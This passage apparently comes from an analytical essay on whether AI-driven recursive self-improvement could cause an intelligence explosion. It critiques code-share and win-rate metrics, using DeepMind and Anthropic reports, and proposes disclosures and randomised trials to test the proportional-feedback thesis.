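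Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account the following month. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

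In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements may describe different months. They could also both be true of the same period. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep its usual pace. A steady trend is therefore compatible with strong feedback, and also with weak feedback and a growing budget.

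### Why shares of work don't measure proportionality

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months in the share of work that Claude leads is weak evidence of an explosion. Even if that work took no staff time, and the staff moved to the remaining 74%, they would get at most 35% more done. The 26-fold rise in AI's share is also a drop of only about a quarter in the human share. A share can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow down whatever happens to AI progress.

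Counting code can also overstate how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if AI makes code easier to write, engineers will write more of it, including code that wasn't worth the effort before. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code without any significant speed-up in progress.

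More fundamentally, a share measures how much AI contributes at one time, whereas the thesis is about how much that contribution grows when AI gets better. Imagine two companies where AI writes 90% of the code. Switching to a model that scores a point higher makes research 20% more productive at the first company but only 2% more productive at the second, so only the first has strong enough feedback to pass the 15% threshold. *What Improves, Who Drives It* makes a similar point about AI agents that improve themselves. They may keep getting better at their tasks while using a fixed method of improvement, so their progress doesn't show that they have become better at improving.

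Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models released in 2025. This comes closer to measuring the feedback because, like TasteVal, it tracks how one skill in AI research changes from one generation to the next. But a win rate doesn't measure how much faster research becomes.

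### What data would test the thesis?

Several of the missing numbers are ones that companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI developers to publish:

- how much computing power they used to train recent models, since public estimates have been unreliable since 2024 and we need them to work out how fast efficiency is growing
- how much of their research budget goes on people, experiments and running AI assistants, the last of which has no public data at all
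- how many researchers and engineers they employ, by seniority
- what share of technical advances came from AI, as opposed to the share of code

The first item may be the most valuable. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. The paper couldn't use Anthropic's 378 categories because the company published only the totals.

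The best evidence on how capability affects research would come from a randomised trial in which some research teams use a newer model and others an older one. The effect of a one-point difference between models would be hard to detect. If teams' results typically differ by about 50%, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a 15% difference would take around 200 teams in each group. If the models were four points apart and each point was worth 15%, about 13 teams in each group would be enough. A company could repeat the trial with each new model to find out whether the effect was growing.

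Such a trial would measure how much AI helps people. To test the thesis itself, a company would have to give several generations of AI the same starting software, data, chips and time, and then compare the best system each could build. Suppose three generations score 100, 110 and 121 on a measure chosen in advance. If their best successors score 110, 121 and 133.1, design ability has grown in proportion to intelligence. If they score 110, 118 and 124, each generation is still a better designer than the last, but the thesis is false over this range.

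Training full-sized successors for an experiment like this would be extremely expensive. A company could instead ask each generation to improve the training of a small model, but the results might not apply to the largest systems, because algorithms seem to improve at different rates at small and large scales.
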